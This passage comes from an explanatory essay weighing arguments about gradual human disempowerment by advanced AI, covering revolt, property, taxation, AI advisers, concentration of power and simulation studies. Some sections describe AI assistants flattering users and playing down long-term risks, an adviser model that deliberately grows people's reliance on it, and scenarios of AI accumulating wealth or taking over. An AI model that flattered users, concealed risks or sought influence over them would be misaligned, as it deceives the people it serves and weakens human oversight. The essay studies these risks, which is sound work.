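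Eibl and Hertog (2024) argue in *From Rents to Welfare* that such differences arise because rulers of oil states hand out welfare when subversive movements threaten to overthrow them, as in Oman in the 1960s and 1970s. Their evidence is a case study of Oman and a statistical comparison of oil-rich and oil-poor states around the world. So people can win concessions from a government that doesn't need their work if they can credibly threaten to overthrow it.

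Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would help people much against a government with advanced AI. A regime can withdraw its concessions once the danger has passed. AI surveillance could also detect nearly all serious threats early, and cheap autonomous drones might make an armed uprising hopeless. If they are right about the technology, people would lose the power to revolt at about the same time as the power to strike.

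### Can property protect people?

Barnett expects people whose wages collapse to live on what they own, much as pensioners and shareholders do now. Each of us is far weaker than everyone else combined, yet most of us don't live in fear of robbery, because the law protects us. Barnett thinks the law could also protect people from AI systems that are collectively much stronger than they are.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, similarly argues that if people own the AI systems and the systems earn no wages, all income goes to people. Even if the systems earned wages, companies could make more systems so easily that competition would push those wages down towards the cost of running them. Governments could also tax the wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. The critique accepts that only a small fraction of people would own much,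 so most of the income would go to them.

Beren Millidge has argued against relying on ownership. According to Kulveit and colleagues, his example is the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting in a strong position. Duvenaud uses the same example. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but most of the new wealth went to others.

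The aristocrats lost power because other people owned the factories. If people own the AI companies, they are in the factory owners' position, and the example doesn't explain how they would lose control. The critique makes the same objection to the paper, arguing that a person can compete well by having AI make as much money as possible for them, so competition gives no obvious reason to let AI keep any of it.

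A legal paper, *How to Count AIs* (2026), describes one way it could happen. It proposes "A-corps", companies that people would own and AI agents would act through. The owner of a successful A-corp might find it worthwhile to pay the AI a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals.

Small payments of this kind could add up. Suppose AI systems control 1% of all wealth, earn 10% a year and reinvest everything. People also earn 10% but spend half of it, so their wealth grows by 5% a year. After about 99 years, AI systems would control half of all wealth. People would be about 125 times richer than at the start, so they might see little reason to object to this relative disempowerment. A tax that took half of the AI systems' returns would stop their share from growing, but people would need a government willing to collect it.

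Duvenaud worries more about what happens later, when land or energy runs short. At first, he expects most goods and services to get cheaper while people relax in luxury apartments. But after the machine economy has doubled enough times, a family living on an acre of land may look "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could run millions of artificial minds. Property taxes alone could push the family out, as they now push some older people out of large houses.

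The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that Earth is a tiny part of the solar system and that people would surely have secured a permanent share of it by then. Duvenaud replied that there might be nobody to make the deal with. He said a city with a single government can protect the jungle next door for the monkeys, but when a city grows one household at a time, someone at the edge always wants a little more land. He admitted he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep even a small income from what they own.

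### Defending one system with another

A tax on AI wealth shifts the problem from the economy to the state, and Kulveit and colleagues expect other defences to move it elsewhere too. If a government supports everyone out of AI revenue, people depend on its payments while it no longer relies on their taxes, which gives it leverage over them. If it protects them from harmful AI-made media, it gains power over what they read and watch. Giving voters more direct control over the government would help restrain it, but would also give more power to whoever can sway the voters.

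The defences could fail together. Suppose the economy, culture and the state each have a 30% chance of no longer serving people. The chance of losing all three is 2.7% if the failures are independent, but could be as high as 30% if they have a single cause. Kulveit and colleagues give some reason to expect a common cause, because firms, governments and individuals will all have their own reasons to replace people with AI. They also point out that problems in one area can spread to the others, as when the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both governments and public attitudes.

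But many governments eventually restricted smoking and tobacco advertising, despite the industry's money. The paper describes the links between systems as indifferent to human values, so a harmful industry can use them to corrupt a government, but a government that still serves people can also use them to repair a market. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate which effect would be stronger, and Duvenaud says it is "not at all clear" whether better coordination or harmful incentives would have more influence in the long run.

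The argument about culture is the hardest to assess. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, which has limited how harmful they can be. Duvenaud mentions the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex and did not last. If AI systems could pass ideas to one another, an ideology that was terrible for people could outlive its human followers.

In one small case, AI helped to spread a personality. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, defensive character that called itself Sydney. People posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in a model from another company. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the actual harm was small.

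*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people will keep such drift in check by choosing what to buy and by copying those who are doing well rather than those whom AI has exploited. This works only if people keep most of the money, which requires that their property be protected.

### Would AI advisers warn people?

An AI adviser is *aligned* with its user if it reliably tries to do what the user wants. Duvenaud calls such advisers the biggest reason for hope, because they could warn people about what was coming and help them respond. The critique also depends heavily on them. On its account, only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If truthful AI told these people they were about to lose control, they would have every reason to stop and would be few enough to reach an agreement.

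Duvenaud thinks warnings may not be enough, because people can all see a problem coming and still fail to coordinate. Companies become more bureaucratic as they age, for instance, even though everyone knows it happens. He also doubts that governments will let people have completely loyal AI advisers. Governments will sensibly forbid AI to help anyone build a bomb, and they may then forbid it to help anyone organise a really effective protest. Officials could end up with AI that does whatever they ask, while everyone else gets "hobbled civilian versions".

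People might not want the warnings anyway. Trying to make the best possible case for gradual disempowerment, the critic imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones selling to customers who would rather not hear that humanity is wasting its future. Their assistants flatter users and are accurate about things that are easy to check, but play down long-term risks. The critic found this story more convincing than expected.

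An adviser could also gain influence just by being used. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who follows an AI's advice with some probability and otherwise does what they would have done without it. The probability rises each time they use the advice and falls when they don't, so an adviser that wants influence can use some of what it has to get more. For example, if each use closes a tenth of the gap between the person's current reliance and complete reliance, someone who starts by following the advice 10% of the time will follow it 89% of the time after 20 uses in a row.

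The model leaves out the possibility that people use advice to make their own plans. For example, a driver whose phone suggests an unusual turn may guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The model also describes what could happen, and doesn't measure how quickly real people come to rely on AI.

### Would a few people stay in charge?

The critique's main objection is that power would pass to a small group of people instead of to AI. Its author guesses that a future in which AI is well aligned and everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Presidents and company bosses would want to keep their power, and they would have the best AI to help them.

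This seems a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control. But people whose bargaining power came from their work would still lose it if nobody needed that work, whether billionaires or machines were in control. Even on the critique's account, states would lose some of their incentive to serve citizens once they no longer needed citizens' labour, and this could concentrate power without anyone setting out to seize it.

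The two sides' views also overlap. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is that people gradually lose their connection to the state and the military automates, and then someone or something takes over much faster, perhaps in a coup. The disagreement still affects what governments should do. Limits on who can command a robot army would help a great deal if the danger is rule by a few, but would help less if it is uncontrolled competition among countries or companies.

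### Would voters act in time?

A slow process gives people time to notice it. The critique argues that we will understand the problem much better once it has begun, and that we will have powerful AI to help us solve it. If everyone were losing out, everyone would have a strong reason to act. *How to Count AIs* adds that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could concentrate support on those who lose their jobs.

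Duvenaud expects elections to continue but to change little. In the interview highlights Wiblin published, he predicts that politicians will all promise to protect people from automation, but that none will have a workable way to slow it down, because their countries would fall behind if they did. Disappointed voters would choose another party, which would face the same pressure. He notes that nobody held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons.

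Duvenaud also expects politics to become more bitter. When people earn their own money, one person's success rarely makes others poorer, but if everyone lives on a fixed total of state payments, the only way to get ahead is to persuade the government to give your group more and someone else less. He thinks that if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, the state would collapse unless it restricted protest.

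Wiblin pointed out a tension here, since people with unlimited free time and AI assistants would be better than ever at making trouble. Duvenaud replied that this was why governments would take away their freedoms. Eibl and Hertog's research suggests that a frightened government might instead buy people off with welfare. Its choice would depend on how much repression cost. AI might make repression cheap, but welfare would also be cheap in an economy hundreds of times larger than today's.

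*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues' paper, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a financial crisis or a political backlash could interrupt it. The objection is fair, though an interruption would help only if people used the time to secure their position.

Irwin and colleagues want governments to start taxing AI use before those governments lose the incentive to do so. Under their proposal, a customer who spent $1 on an AI model's output might pay another 10 cents in tax. Like the dockworkers' contract, the tax is meant to secure terms while people still have leverage. A law can last longer than a contract, but a later government can repeal it.

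Duvenaud sees a similar timing problem on a larger scale. People now have plenty of influence but coordinate badly. AI may make it much easier to reach and enforce agreements, including between countries, but by then people may have too little influence to shape them. He puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%. This is a personal judgement, and it presumably includes the faster kinds of takeover he also fears.

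### Simulations and early observations

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates governments that use very capable AI and keep reacting to visible crises. They lose the staff who could plan ahead, and they hand more decisions to AI, which leaves them with even less use for human judgement. In the simulation, human institutions pass the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a formal way to challenge AI decisions.

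Those figures are not forecasts. Sahoo assumes that institutions can't realistically recover once they fall below a threshold, and that each loss of human capacity encourages the next, so it is unsurprising that safeguards only delay the outcome. The result might be quite different if voters in the model could notice the decline and pay to reverse it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in real conversations between people and chatbots. It does not treat deferring to an AI as a problem in itself. It calls the disempowerment it studies "situational" to distinguish it from the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which would be more permanent and would affect whole institutions.

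The paper suggests how one might lead to the other. Before people have to compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with people who use AI. The people using AI will win the work if they are more efficient, even if what they produce reflects human values less well. Important parts of the economy and culture could then drift away from what people want while people still nominally do the jobs. This step is an argument, and chatbot conversations alone can't show whether it is happening.

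Nobody has yet observed a state neglecting its citizens because AI had replaced their labour, which is unsurprising because states still depend heavily on human workers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws. Growth in national income would be a poor indicator, because the economy could boom while people lost control of it.
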